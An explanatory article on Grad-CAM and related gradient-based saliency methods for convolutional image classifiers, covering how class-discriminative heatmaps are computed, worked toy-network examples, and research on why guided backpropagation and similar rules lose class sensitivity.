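# Class-discriminative localisation with Grad-CAM, and how saliency maps are evaluated

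## What a saliency map of an image classifier is

Grad-CAM, short for gradient-weighted class activation mapping, is a method for drawing a heatmap over a picture to mark the regions that support one class an image classifier could choose. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, designed it for convolutional neural networks, the family of programs that dominated image recognition in the 2010s. Its output is a saliency map: a heatmap over an image that gives each region a value for its importance to a model's output. Software usually displays the map as a colour overlay that runs from blue for low values to red for high ones. (Vision scientists use the same term for maps of where human eyes come to rest, which is a separate subject.)

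Engineers use saliency maps to check, for instance, whether a classifier recognises a boat by its hull or by the water around it. It is harder to establish whether the maps are accurate enough for this. Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues (2026), in *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision*, reviewed 57 papers on Grad-CAM and related methods and found that the papers often measure map quality with protocols whose results are not directly comparable.

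### From pixels to class scores

A colour image enters the network as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue. A convolutional layer slides many small filters across its input. At every position, a filter multiplies the numbers beneath it by its own weights, which are learned during training, and adds up the products. Each filter therefore produces a new grid, called a feature map, with large values wherever the local pattern matches the filter. A layer has one feature map for each of its filters, or channels. The feature map of channel k is usually written A^k, and its value, or activation, at row i and column j is written A^k_ij.

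The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, comes after a convolution. It leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero: ReLU(t) = max(0, t). Without a non-linear step like this, a stack of layers would be equivalent to a single linear layer. Pooling layers then shrink the maps. The usual kind, 2-by-2 max-pooling, keeps the largest value in each 2-by-2 block, which halves the height and width.

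*Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (Simonyan and Zisserman, 2014) described the network now known as VGG-16, which has thirteen convolutional layers with small filters, five max-pooling layers and three fully connected layers. Its input is 224 by 224 pixels. Each pooling layer halves the width and height, so the last convolutional layer, which comes after four of them, produces 512 feature maps of 14 by 14. The fifth pooling layer reduces these to 7 by 7.

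Each output of a fully connected layer is a weighted sum of all the numbers in those maps, with a separate weight for each position in each map. An activation at the top left can therefore affect the output differently from the same activation at the bottom right. In VGG-16, the first fully connected layer takes 7 × 7 × 512 = 25,088 numbers as input, and the last produces 1,000, one for each class.

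*Network In Network* (2013) proposed a simpler ending, global average pooling, which replaces each feature map with its mean:

(1/Z) Σ_i Σ_j A^k_ij, where Z is the number of positions in the map.

Global average pooling has no weights to train, which removes one source of overfitting (fitting the training images so closely that accuracy on new ones suffers). It also discards position, since the mean is the same wherever in the map the activation occurred. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced ResNet, a family of very deep networks that add the input of each small block of layers to the block's output. These networks end with global average pooling of 7-by-7 maps, followed by one fully connected layer.

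Both networks were trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs whose 2012 challenge set has 1,000 classes and about 1.28 million training images. The PASCAL VOC 2007 benchmark has only 9,963 images and 20 classes, but its annotators drew boxes around the objects, and one photograph may contain several classes.

The numbers that come out of the final layer are the class scores, written y^c for class c. They can be negative, and they have no fixed scale. The softmax turns them into probabilities that add up to 1:

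p^c = exp(y^c) / Σ_d exp(y^d), where the sum runs over all classes d.

If every class score rises by the same amount, the softmax probabilities don't change. The probability of "cat" can also rise while the cat score stays the same, because the score for "dog" has dropped. Selvaraju and colleagues use y^c, the class score before the softmax, so a change in a rival class's score alone does not affect their calculation.

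The gradient of a class score y^c with respect to a layer's activations is a list of slopes, one for each activation. Each slope, written ∂y^c/∂A^k_ij, is the rate at which y^c would change if that activation rose slightly while all the others in the layer stayed fixed. Backpropagation, which is also used in training, computes all of these slopes in one backward pass and can continue to the input to give a slope for every pixel. Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari (2021), in *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks*, describe the pixel version as a linear approximation to the network at one particular image. The approximation is accurate for small changes but may be a poor guide to what would happen if a whole region disappeared.

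### From a coarse grid to a picture

Grad-CAM normally takes its feature maps from the last convolutional layer. Selvaraju and colleagues expected that layer to offer the best compromise between meaning and spatial layout, because its channels respond to things like object parts and it comes before the fully connected layers, which discard the spatial arrangement. However, the layer's maps have low resolution. A 14-by-14 map has one value for every 256 pixels of the input.

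Upsampling enlarges the grid to the size of the photograph. The usual method, bilinear interpolation, gives each pixel an average of the four nearest grid values, weighted towards the nearer ones. The resulting map looks smooth but contains no more information than the grid, so a dog's collar six pixels wide cannot stand out from the neck.

The edges of such a map are also approximate because each cell of the grid sits over a block of 16 by 16 pixels, but its activation depends on a far larger patch. Simonyan and Zisserman note that two stacked layers of 3-by-3 filters already cover a patch of 5 by 5, and three cover 7 by 7. Continuing this calculation through VGG-16, including its pooling layers, gives a patch 196 pixels wide at the last convolutional layer, which is most of the width of the image. Assigning the cell's value to the block in the middle of that patch is a convention that works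 to the extent that the content that mattered lay near the centre.

### Three questions that one heatmap may seem to answer

A viewer who sees a red patch on a photograph with the label "boat" can take it in at least three ways.

- Where is the boat?
- Which regions raised the score for "boat"?
- What favours "boat" over some other class?

The boat's location depends only on the photograph, and people can settle it by drawing a box, whereas the regions that raised the score also depend on the network. Here, evidence means the parts of an image whose content changes the class score of the model under study, whether upwards or downwards, and faithfulness means the degree to which a map marks that evidence. Eshghi and colleagues distinguish faithfulness from localisation, which is the agreement between a map and a box or mask. They warn that a faithful map may expose a shortcut that users would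 rather the model did not take.

Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015), in *Analyzing Classifiers*, found such a shortcut on PASCAL VOC 2007. They compared a deep convolutional network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that condenses statistics about an image's small patches into one long vector and scores it with a linear rule. The two were fairly close on boats, with an average precision of 77.20% for the deep network and 70.88% for the Fisher vector classifier. Average precision measures how well a classifier ranks images with a boat above images without one. Bach and colleagues then used layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backwards from each classifier's score and divides it among the pixels. Most of the positive share lay on the boat for the deep network, but on the water below it for the Fisher vector classifier.

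Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, gave a deep network and a Fisher vector classifier a picture of a shipwreck on land. The outline of the wreck still counted towards "boat" in the deep network. The Fisher vector classifier's map showed strong evidence against "boat", and it labelled the picture "aeroplane". In other pictures, where a boat stood partly below the horizon, the boat's pixels lowered this classifier's boat score because they hid some of the water.

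For this classifier, a heatmap that peaks on the water shows what raised the score but not where the boat is. A heatmap that peaks on the hull would match the annotators' box but misrepresent what the model used. If maps were scored by their overlap with the box, the hull map would score higher.

The evidence that favours "boat" over another class depends on what the other class is. Water is a good reason to prefer "boat" to "sofa". But if a similar classifier had to tell a ferry from a canoe, water might raise both scores equally, and under softmax an equal rise leaves the ratio of their probabilities unchanged. In other cases, the background can be what separates two classes. Ayyar and colleagues cite a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the presence of snow.

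The boat finding relies on heatmaps, whose reliability is in question, and the shipwreck is a single picture. The class "horse" offers better evidence because the suspected cue was easy to edit, so its effect could be tested without a heatmap. Lapuschkin and colleagues report that about a fifth of the horse pictures had a copyright tag near the bottom, and that the Fisher vector classifier relied on it. In their examples, cutting out the tag made the classifier miss the horse, and pasting it onto a picture of a sports car changed the answer from "car" to "horse".

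Deep networks can also rely on irrelevant cues. The same team found that the deep network recognised some aeroplanes partly by the uniform blue border added when the software padded images into squares, and that a different padding method strongly affected the output. Using the background is not always a defect. The Fisher vector classifier used rail tracks as evidence for "train", and a person might well do the same. A saliency map can at best show that the model used a cue, and whether that cue is sensible depends on the task.

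### A small network to calculate with

Real networks have too many weights for anyone to follow a score back to its source by hand, so a toy version is useful. Suppose the last convolutional layer has just two channels and each feature map is 2 by 2. Write the top row first and put a semicolon before the bottom row. For one image the maps are

A1 = [4, 0; 0, 2] and A2 = [0, 3; 1, 0],

with A1 and A2 standing for A^1 and A^2. One fully connected layer without a bias (a constant added to the sum) turns these eight numbers into a cat score and a dog score. The cat weights are [3, 0; 0, 0] on A1 and [0, −1; −1, 0] on A2. The dog weights are [−1, 0; 0, 0] on A1 and [0, 4; 0, 0] on A2.

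To get a score, multiply each activation by its weight and add everything up:

- y^cat = (3 × 4) + (−1 × 3) + (−1 × 1) = 12 − 3 − 1 = 8
- y^dog = (−1 × 4) + (4 × 3) = −4 + 12 = 8

The scores are equal, so the softmax gives each class a probability of one half. The two eights come from different places:

| Position | A1 | A2 | Contribution to cat | Contribution to dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 0 | +12 | −4 |
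| Top right | 0 | 3 | −3 | +12 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | | 8 | 8 |

Only the top-left position supports "cat", and the top right and bottom left count against it. Only the top right supports "dog", and the top left counts against it. Subtracting the dog column from the cat column compares the classes directly. The top left favours "cat" over "dog" by 16, the top right favours "dog" by 15 and the bottom left favours "dog" by 1, so the differences cancel and the classes tie. Finding where the cat is in the photograph would require looking at the picture, because these numbers don't show its location.

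The gradients are also easy to read off, because in a single linear layer the slope of a score with respect to an activation is the weight on that activation. If the 4 in A1 became a 5, the cat score would rise by 3, from 8 to 11. The straight-line approximation is exact here for changes of any size, which is not the case in deeper networks.

This network's class scores depend on where activations occur. Swapping the 4 and the 2 in A1 lowers the cat score from 8 to 2, although the mean of A1 stays at 1.5. A network that ended in global average pooling would give the same scores for both arrangements. The activation of 2 at the bottom right of A1 has zero weight for both classes, so changing it would not affect either score.

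## Class discrimination, and why early gradient visualisations lacked it

A saliency method is class-discriminative if, given an image with evidence for two classes, it produces a different map for each class and each map marks the regions that support its class. Class sensitivity is the weaker property that the map changes when the class does. A program that drew a new pattern of random dots for every class name would be class-sensitive but not class-discriminative, because the dots would not mark relevant regions.

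Selvaraju and colleagues say a good visual explanation should be both class-discriminative and high-resolution, and a method can have either quality alone. An edge detector, which marks every abrupt change in brightness, outlines each whisker sharply but produces the same image for every class. A 14-by-14 heatmap is blurry, but it may still highlight the cat for "cat" and the dog for "dog".

Faithfulness, by contrast, describes a single map. Maps for a cat and a dog can be class-discriminative but unfaithful if each covers only the ears and misses fur that contributed just as much to the score. Faithful maps for two classes can also be almost identical, as when the classifier uses the water as evidence for both the ferry and the canoe. Similar maps are therefore a fault only when the evidence for the classes differs. Selvaraju and colleagues illustrate class discrimination with a photograph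 of a cat and a dog and expect each map to highlight its own animal, which assumes that the classifier uses the animals as evidence.

### Three ways back through a ReLU

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, proposed the simplest gradient map. They start from a linear classifier, whose score is a weighted sum of the pixels, so the size of a pixel's weight measures its importance. For a deep network, they replace the weight with the slope of the class score at each pixel. They take the absolute value of each slope and keep the largest of the three colour values at every pixel. A pixel is bright in the map if a small change to it would raise or lower the class score a lot. They expected such pixels to lie on the object.

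The deconvolutional network, or deconvnet, had a different purpose. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, wanted to see which pattern in an image had excited a particular feature map. They keep one activation, set the others in its layer to zero and work back to the pixels in three repeated steps:

- Unpooling returns each value to the position that won the max-pooling, which the forward pass has recorded in so-called switches.
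- Rectification applies a ReLU to the result.
- Filtering applies the layer's own filters, flipped vertically and horizontally.

Zeiler and Fergus rectify their reconstructions because feature maps are never negative after a ReLU, and a valid reconstruction should not be negative either. Ayyar and colleagues later justified the same step differently, saying that it passes back only positive influences on the output.

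A feature map can respond strongly to parts of an image that do not support the class. In one of Zeiler and Fergus's photographs, which contains several objects, the strongest feature map in the fifth layer responded to faces. But when they slid a grey square across the picture, the probability of the correct class fell when the square covered the dog.

In *Striving for Simplicity*, Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) trained a network without max-pooling, and therefore without the switches the deconvnet relies on. The deconvnet gave no sharp, recognisable structure for the network's higher layers, so they introduced guided backpropagation. It follows the ordinary gradient but also discards every negative signal during the backward pass, to block the contribution of neurons that lower the activation of the unit under study. The resulting pictures were cleaner than the deconvnet's,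 and they noted that neither method computes a true gradient.

Simonyan and colleagues had already shown that the deconvnet's unpooling and filtering match what backpropagation does at pooling and convolutional layers. The two methods differ only at the ReLU. *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018) puts all three rules into one notation. For the i-th ReLU of a layer, y_i is its input in the forward pass (y^c is still the class score). R_i is the signal arriving from above in the backward pass, and T_i is the signal it passes down. The indicator I(t) is 1 if t is positive and 0 otherwise.

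- Plain gradient: T_i = I(y_i) R_i
- Deconvnet: T_i = I(R_i) R_i
- Guided backpropagation: T_i = I(y_i) I(R_i) R_i

Nie and colleagues call I(y_i) the forward ReLU and I(R_i) the backward ReLU. Four cases cover everything that can happen:

| Input y_i | Arriving signal R_i | Plain gradient | Deconvnet | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | −2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
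| −1 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second row matters most for class discrimination. It describes an active unit that counts against the class, and only the plain gradient preserves this negative evidence.

### Four units and two classes

Suppose four hidden units are active for an image. Two have the incoming filter f and two have g, where f and g are orthogonal patterns of pixel weights, each of length one. They are orthogonal if, for instance, f covers the left half of the image and g the right half.

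| Unit | Filter | Weight for cat | Weight for dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | f | 2 | −2 |
| 2 | f | −1 | 1 |
| 3 | g | 1 | −1 |
| 4 | g | −2 | 2 |

The plain gradient multiplies each filter by its weight and adds up the results:

- cat: 2f − f + g − 2g = f − g
- dog: −2f + f − g + 2g = −f + g

These two vectors point in opposite directions, so their cosine similarity is −1 (it is 1 for vectors with the same direction and 0 for orthogonal ones). The left half of the image raises the cat score and lowers the dog score, and the right half does the reverse.

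Dropping the negative signals leaves 2f + g for cat and f + 2g for dog. Their dot product is 2 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 4 and each has length √5, so the cosine is 4/5 = 0.8. All four units are active, so the deconvnet and guided backpropagation give the same result here. The cat map is still stronger in the left half and the dog map in the right, but each map now marks both halves. The coefficients can no longer be negative, so the cosine cannot be negative for any choice of weights.

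The maps become more similar as the number of units grows. Suppose each filter has 100 units instead of two, and every class weight is drawn at random from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For any class, the positive weights on f then add up to about 40, give or take 6, and so do the positive weights on g. Every class therefore gets a map close to 40f + 40g, and the cosine between two such maps is typically about 0.99. In the plain gradient, the positive and negative weights largely cancel, leaving a total for each filter of around zero, give or take 10, which differs from class to class.

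Simonyan and colleagues display the absolute value of the plain gradient, which hides whether a region supports a class or opposes it. In the example, the vectors f − g and −f + g have the same absolute values, so the maps for cat and dog would be identical, though this is a special case because the vectors are exact opposites.

### Why guided backpropagation returns the picture

Nie and colleagues use a similar averaging argument to prove something stronger: in a simple random network, guided backpropagation approximately reproduces the input image. Their network has an input x, one convolutional layer with N filters and a ReLU, and a fully connected layer that produces the class scores. All weights are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation c. Write w_i for filter i, x_j for the patch of the image at position j, and V_ij for the weight that connects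 filter i at position j to the chosen class. Up to a scaling factor, the part of the guided map that belongs to patch j is

Σ_i ReLU(V_ij) I(w_i · x_j) w_i.

This expression is exact, and the proof then takes four steps.

1. With many filters, the average over filters is close to its expected value.
2. The class weights are independent of the filters, so the expected value splits into a product. One factor is the mean of ReLU(V_ij), which equals c/√(2π) for every class. The formula depends on the class only through V_ij, so the class drops out at this step.
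3. The other factor is the average of the active filters. Random filters point equally in all directions, and the forward ReLU keeps the half that points towards the patch. Their sideways components cancel, which leaves (c/√(2π)) x_j/‖x_j‖, a copy of the patch rescaled to length one.
4. Putting the overlapping patches back in place yields the image x, provided that all patches have the same length ‖x_j‖ and one ignores the borders.

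Patches of a real photograph do not all have the same length, and Nie and colleagues present equal length as an idealisation. When the lengths differ, the sum still returns the picture, but with each pixel rescaled by an amount that depends on the patches around it, and the result does not depend on the class in either case.

A second theorem shows that the plain gradient and deconvnet maps both approximate Gaussian noise in the same network. The plain gradient uses V_ij instead of ReLU(V_ij), and V_ij has mean zero, so no copy of the patch survives. The deconvnet keeps ReLU(V_ij) but omits the forward ReLU, so it averages over all the filters, and that average is also zero. Recovering the image in this network therefore requires both the forward and backward ReLU masks.

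The number of filters this requires depends on their size. For filters of 3 by 3 pixels and three colours, Nie and colleagues estimate that keeping the error in the averaged filter below 0.1 takes at most around a thousand filters. In a fully connected layer on a 224-by-224 colour image, each "filter" has 150,528 numbers, so the layer would need far more of them.

The extensions to realistic networks have weaker support. Max-pooling mostly selects positive activations, so it can substitute for the missing forward ReLU and make the deconvnet behave like guided backpropagation. This holds only with high probability, since a pooling window may pass over some positive activations or contain none. Nie and colleagues suggest that these mismatches cause the texture-like artefacts in deconvnet maps. They also show that in deeper random networks the signal reaching the first layer is again approximately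 Gaussian with mean zero. This result relies on independence approximations that are reasonable for wide layers.

Nie and colleagues have no theorem for trained networks. Trained first-layer filters respond to edges, so patches without edges disappear and the image is only partly recovered. To argue that the maps do not depend on the class, they compare the weights leading into two randomly chosen units of VGG-16's first fully connected layer. The two histograms look nearly the same, from which they infer that all units in that layer have nearly the same guided map. Any positive mixture of those maps would then give the same picture for every class. But two sets of weights can have identical histograms and still have their largest values in different positions, so the claim about trained networks depends on the experiments.

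### What the experiments found

Nie and colleagues began with a photograph of a tabby cat and a three-layer network with random weights and 256 filters of 7 by 7 pixels. Guided backpropagation gave a recognisable cat, and the other two methods gave noise. Guided backpropagation also gave noise when a fully connected layer of 4,096 units replaced the convolutional layer. Even 70,000 such units, on an image reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, produced a worse picture than 64 convolutional filters. Adding max-pooling to the convolutional network made the deconvnet's map recognisable, as expected from the theory. In a VGG-16 with random weights, which therefore could not classify anything, both the deconvnet and guided backpropagation reproduced the fine detail of the photograph.

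They then measured class sensitivity on 10,000 ImageNet images. For each image they chose two classes at random, computed a map for each class and took the Euclidean distance between the maps. The average distance was much larger for the plain gradient than for the deconvnet or guided backpropagation, whether the VGG-16 had random or trained weights.

Another test used an adversarial example, an image with a tiny perturbation designed to cause an error. The perturbation made the trained network label a panda as a busby, a tall fur hat. The plain gradient map changed considerably, while the other two hardly changed. This is only one example, and the perturbation alters the state of many ReLUs as well as the predicted class, so the distances over 10,000 images are stronger evidence.

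Nie and colleagues also loaded trained weights into VGG-16 only up to the start of its fifth convolutional block and left the later layers random. The guided maps looked almost the same as those from the fully trained network. The fully connected layers, which turn features into class scores, therefore had little effect on the map. This result fits the theory's main claim about trained networks without relying on the histograms.

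### Whether the plain gradient discriminates

Selvaraju and colleagues describe the plain gradient, the deconvnet and guided backpropagation as not class-discriminative, and say the methods' maps for different classes are "nearly identical". The pair of maps they show in support comes from guided backpropagation. Nie and colleagues found the plain gradient highly class-sensitive but noisy. They present this as confirming earlier observations, including those in Mahendran and Vedaldi's *Salient Deconvolutional Networks* (2016).

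Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, take a third position. They say input-level maps look like white noise and so are not class-specific in practice. They attribute the noise to shattered gradients, the tendency of a deep network's gradients to vary erratically between nearby inputs. They state this as background and do not measure it. Their description also fits guided backpropagation poorly, since its maps are clean and lack class specificity for the reason Nie and colleagues identified.

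Part of the disagreement arises because the definition has two parts. The measured distances contradict "nearly identical" for the plain gradient, but a large distance establishes only class sensitivity. The plain gradient also had a large distance in the untrained VGG-16, where its maps were noise and could not have marked a cat or a dog. A different test is needed to determine whether the plain gradient of a trained network marks the right regions for each class.

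Simonyan and colleagues tested whether their maps could find objects by using each map to start a colour-based segmentation and drawing a box round the result. In the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge, which allowed five guesses per image, this gave an error of 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner. Their network had trained on class labels alone, so the maps evidently carry some information about where objects are. But the result does not show whether the maps distinguish between classes. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) point out in *When Explanations Lie* that ImageNet pictures contain only a single object class each, which conceals class insensitivity. A method that marked the only object, whichever class it was given, would do just as well.

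The evidence that the deconvnet and guided backpropagation lack class discrimination is much firmer than it is for the plain gradient. The plain gradient's sensitivity to class is well supported, but it is unclear whether a viewer can find the class-specific regions in the noise.

### Other rules that drop negative signals

Sixt and colleagues found the same failing in a wider group of methods that replace the gradient with a relevance score. One common rule, called z⁺, divides a unit's relevance among the units below it in proportion to their positive contributions and ignores the negative ones. Deep Taylor decomposition and excitation backpropagation use this rule, and so does one version of layer-wise relevance propagation, the family of methods behind the boat maps of Bach and Lapuschkin's teams. (Those maps compared two classifiers on one class, so class insensitivity alone would not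 explain the difference between them.)

Each backward step under the z⁺ rule multiplies the relevance by a matrix with no negative entries. Sixt and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a long chain of such matrices approaches a matrix of rank one. A rank-one matrix turns every input into a multiple of the same vector, and rescaling the map for display removes the scaling factor.

This can happen quickly. In a network with two units per layer, each unit might pass 60% of its relevance to the matching unit below and 40% to the other. If "cat" starts at (1, 0) and "dog" at (0, 1), their cosine similarity is 0. After one layer they are (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6), with a cosine of 0.92. After two layers they are (0.52, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.52), with a cosine of 0.997.

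To measure this convergence in real networks, Sixt and colleagues sent pairs of random signals backwards from the top of each network. Under almost all the modified rules, the two signals reached a cosine similarity of at least 0.99. They also compared VGG-16 maps for the correct class and a random class, using a structural similarity index that equals 1 for identical images. The converging methods scored very close to 1, and the others scored between 0.4 and 0.8.

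The rank-one theorem does not cover guided backpropagation or the deconvnet, because a backward ReLU makes the calculation non-linear. Sixt and colleagues describe this as a different failure and refer to Nie and colleagues for the explanation. In both cases, though, the rule discards or separates off negative signals. DeepLIFT, which explains the change in a score relative to a reference image, lets positive and negative relevance influence each other on the way back. It was the only modified method to pass Sixt and colleagues' tests, and when they removed that interaction it converged like the rest. Keeping some negative relevance is not enough, because a common setting of layer-wise relevance propagation does so and still converged.

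*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) interprets the maps more favourably, as representing the input information that the network used in its decision rather than scoring each input. It thus ties the maps to the decision, a connection that Nie and colleagues deny in principle. Neither account justifies reading a guided map as support for one class over another. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of such methods, still gives guided backpropagation as its example of a modified rule that fails sanity checks, which test whether a map responds to changes in the model.

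One attempt to restore class sensitivity uses a gradient-like rule in the fully connected layers and a mostly positive rule in the convolutional layers. Sixt and colleagues found that, with this hybrid on VGG-16, the upper layers could brighten or dim whole areas of the map but could not change which details appeared within them. CAM and Grad-CAM take their maps from the last convolutional layer, so they avoid the long backward chain. Selvaraju and colleagues use guided backpropagation only for fine detail, multiplying its output by the coarser Grad-CAM map.

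## How CAM and Grad-CAM weight feature maps

Zhou and colleagues introduced class activation mapping (CAM) in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (2016). CAM multiplies each feature map of the last convolutional layer by a channel weight, a single number that depends on the chosen class, and adds up the results. Grad-CAM also uses one weight per channel but calculates it differently.

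### CAM as an exchange of two sums

CAM requires a network that ends in global average pooling and one fully connected layer. The pooling reduces feature map k to its mean, and the last layer multiplies that mean by w_k^c, the trained weight connecting channel k to class c. Leaving out any bias, Selvaraju and colleagues write the class score as

y^c = Σ_k w_k^c (1/Z) Σ_i Σ_j A^k_ij.

This formula averages over positions first and then adds up the channels. Because w_k^c is the same at every position, the two sums can change places:

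y^c = (1/Z) Σ_i Σ_j [ Σ_k w_k^c A^k_ij ].

The expression in square brackets has one value for each position, and these values form the CAM map. The class score is therefore the mean of the map. In a 7-by-7 map, a cell with the value 6 adds 6/49 to the score, and a cell with the value −6 subtracts 6/49.

The exchange would fail in VGG-16. Its first fully connected layer has a separate weight for every position in every map, so there is no single w_k^c for a channel. Two more fully connected layers follow, with ReLUs in between. The ReLU of a sum is generally not the sum of the ReLUs, so the score does not split into one term per position. Global max pooling, which some researchers have used for localisation, would also prevent the exchange, because the maximum of a weighted sum of maps is generally not the weighted sum of their maxima.

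Using CAM on VGG-16 requires replacing the fully connected layers and retraining the network. In Selvaraju and colleagues' comparison, the altered network's top-1 error on ImageNet was about three percentage points higher than the original's. A standard ResNet already ends in the layers CAM needs, so it can be used unchanged.

### Grad-CAM step by step

Grad-CAM gets its channel weights from the gradient, so it works on a trained network as it stands. The calculation has six steps.

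1. Run the image through the network, and keep the class score y^c and the feature maps A^k of the chosen layer, taken after their ReLU.
2. Put a signal of 1 on class c and 0 on every other class, and backpropagate it to the chosen layer. This gives the slope ∂y^c/∂A^k_ij for every activation.
3. Average the slopes of each channel over all positions to get its weight: α_k^c = (1/Z) Σ_i Σ_j ∂y^c/∂A^k_ij.
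4. Multiply each feature map by its weight and add up the results: Σ_k α_k^c A^k.
5. Apply a ReLU, so that negative cells become zero.
6. Enlarge the grid to the size of the photograph by bilinear interpolation and rescale its values for display.

For the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, step 2 produces 14 × 14 × 512 = 100,352 slopes, and step 3 averages them into 512 weights, one per feature map. The next layer, max-pooling, passes a signal back only to the position with the largest value in each 2-by-2 block, so at most 49 of the 196 slopes in a feature map can be nonzero. Grad-CAM still multiplies all 196 positions by the averaged weight.

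If every activation in map k rose by a very small amount δ, the class score would change by Z × α_k^c × δ. The weight α_k^c therefore measures how sensitive the score is to a uniform increase across the map. Selvaraju and colleagues call it a partial linearisation of the layers that follow.

Selvaraju and colleagues also used the weights without drawing a heatmap. They used a separate technique to name the channels of a VGG-16 trained to recognise places after the visual concepts they respond to, then listed the channels with the highest and lowest weights. For a picture of a bookstore, the channels with high positive weights included "book" and "shelf", and those with negative weights included "sky", "road", "water" and "car". A channel with a strongly negative weight does not change the heatmap if its feature map is all zeros, because it adds nothing to the sum.

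Grad-CAM takes little compute because it needs only one forward pass and part of a backward pass. Zeiler and Fergus covered one patch of the image at a time with a grey square, which takes a new forward pass for each patch.

### The maps for the small network

The small network has the feature maps A1 = [4, 0; 0, 2] and A2 = [0, 3; 1, 0]. Its cat weights are [3, 0; 0, 0] on A1 and [0, −1; −1, 0] on A2, and these are also the slopes of the cat score. Averaging them over the four positions gives the channel weights for "cat":

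- α_1 = (3 + 0 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.75
- α_2 = (0 − 1 − 1 + 0)/4 = −0.5

The dog weights are [−1, 0; 0, 0] and [0, 4; 0, 0], and their averages give channel weights of −0.25 and 1 for "dog". The weighted sums and final maps are as follows.

| Position | Cat, before the ReLU | Cat map | Dog, before the ReLU | Dog map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 3 | 3 | −1 | 0 |
| Top right | −1.5 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Bottom left | −0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
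| Bottom right | 1.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0 |

The cat map is [3, 0; 0, 1.5] and the dog map is [0, 3; 1, 0]. The cat map peaks at the top left, the only position that supports "cat", and the dog map peaks at the top right, the only position that supports "dog". No cell is nonzero in both maps, so their cosine similarity is 0.

Each map also has a weaker second mark. In the cat map, the bottom right reaches half the peak value, although it contributes nothing to the cat score. Only the top left has a slope of 3, but averaging turned that slope into a weight of 0.75 for all of A1, including the activation of 2 at the bottom right. The mark at the bottom left of the dog map arises in the same way.

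### Where CAM and Grad-CAM coincide

On a network that ends in global average pooling and one fully connected layer, averaging the slopes loses nothing. The class score is y^c = Σ_k w_k^c (1/Z) Σ_i Σ_j A^k_ij, and each activation appears in it exactly once, with the factor w_k^c/Z. Its slope is therefore

∂y^c/∂A^k_ij = w_k^c/Z,

which does not depend on i or j. The average of Z equal numbers is that same number, so α_k^c = w_k^c/Z. Before the ReLU, the Grad-CAM map is the CAM map divided by Z. Rescaling for display removes this constant, and the only remaining difference is that Grad-CAM sets negative values to zero.

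In the 2017 conference version of the Grad-CAM paper, Selvaraju and colleagues state that the two weights are equal, but the later journal version includes a constant factor of 1/Z. This constant does not affect which regions stand out.

To compare CAM with Grad-CAM on the small network, suppose we replace its last layer with global average pooling and give "cat" the weights 3 and −2, which are the sums of the old weights on each channel. The means of A1 and A2 are 1.5 and 1, so the new cat score is 3 × 1.5 − 2 × 1 = 2.5. The CAM map is 3 × A1 − 2 × A2 = [12, −6; −2, 6], whose mean is also 2.5. Dividing the map by Z = 4 gives [3, −1.5; −0.5, 1.5], which is the Grad-CAM sum for the original network.

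Both networks therefore have the same Grad-CAM map for "cat", although they calculate the score differently. The bottom right adds 1.5 to the score in the pooling network but nothing in the original. Because Grad-CAM averages the slopes, it in effect treats every network as if pooling followed the chosen layer.

The equality holds for a standard ResNet at its last convolutional layer, provided the feature maps are taken from the output of the last block, after the addition and the final ReLU. These are the maps the network pools. At any earlier point, further filters and ReLUs lie between the maps and the score, so the slopes can vary with position and the proof no longer applies.

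### Why the maps separate classes

All classes share the same feature maps, because the image passes through the network only once. The class enters the calculation only through the channel weights. Before the ReLU, the difference between the cat map and the dog map is

Σ_k (α_k^cat − α_k^dog) A^k.

The maps for the two classes differ at a position if the channels active there have different weights for each class. In a trained network, some channels of the last convolutional layer may respond to a cat's ears and others to a dog's muzzle, so each group is active over its own animal. Training gives the first group higher weights for "cat" and the second higher weights for "dog".

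The separation fails if the active channels don't distinguish the classes. If a channel responded to any kind of fur, its feature map would cover both animals, and changing its weight could only brighten or dim them together.

Grad-CAM uses the true gradient, unlike guided backpropagation, so channels that lower a class's score keep their negative weights. In the small network, A2 has a cat weight of −0.5, which removes the top right from the cat map.

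The chosen output can be something other than an image class. Selvaraju and colleagues applied Grad-CAM to a network that answers questions about pictures, and asked the network what colour a fire hydrant was. The map for "red" lay on the red lower part, the map for "yellow" on the yellow cap, and the map for "yellow and red" covered the whole hydrant. This is only one picture, but it shows that the maps can separate parts of a single object, not just two animals.

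### The ReLU and the treatment of gradients

To test their design choices, Selvaraju and colleagues changed one step at a time and measured top-1 localisation error on ImageNet. This is the share of images for which the network's first guess at the class is wrong or the box drawn from its map does not match the annotated box. The journal version reports these results:

| Version of Grad-CAM | Top-1 localisation error (%) |
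|---|---|
| Standard | 59.65 |
| Without the final ReLU | 74.98 |
| Absolute value of each slope | 58.19 |
| Maximum slope instead of the average | 59.96 |
| Guided backpropagation's rule at each ReLU | 59.14 |
| The deconvnet's rule at each ReLU | 83.95 |

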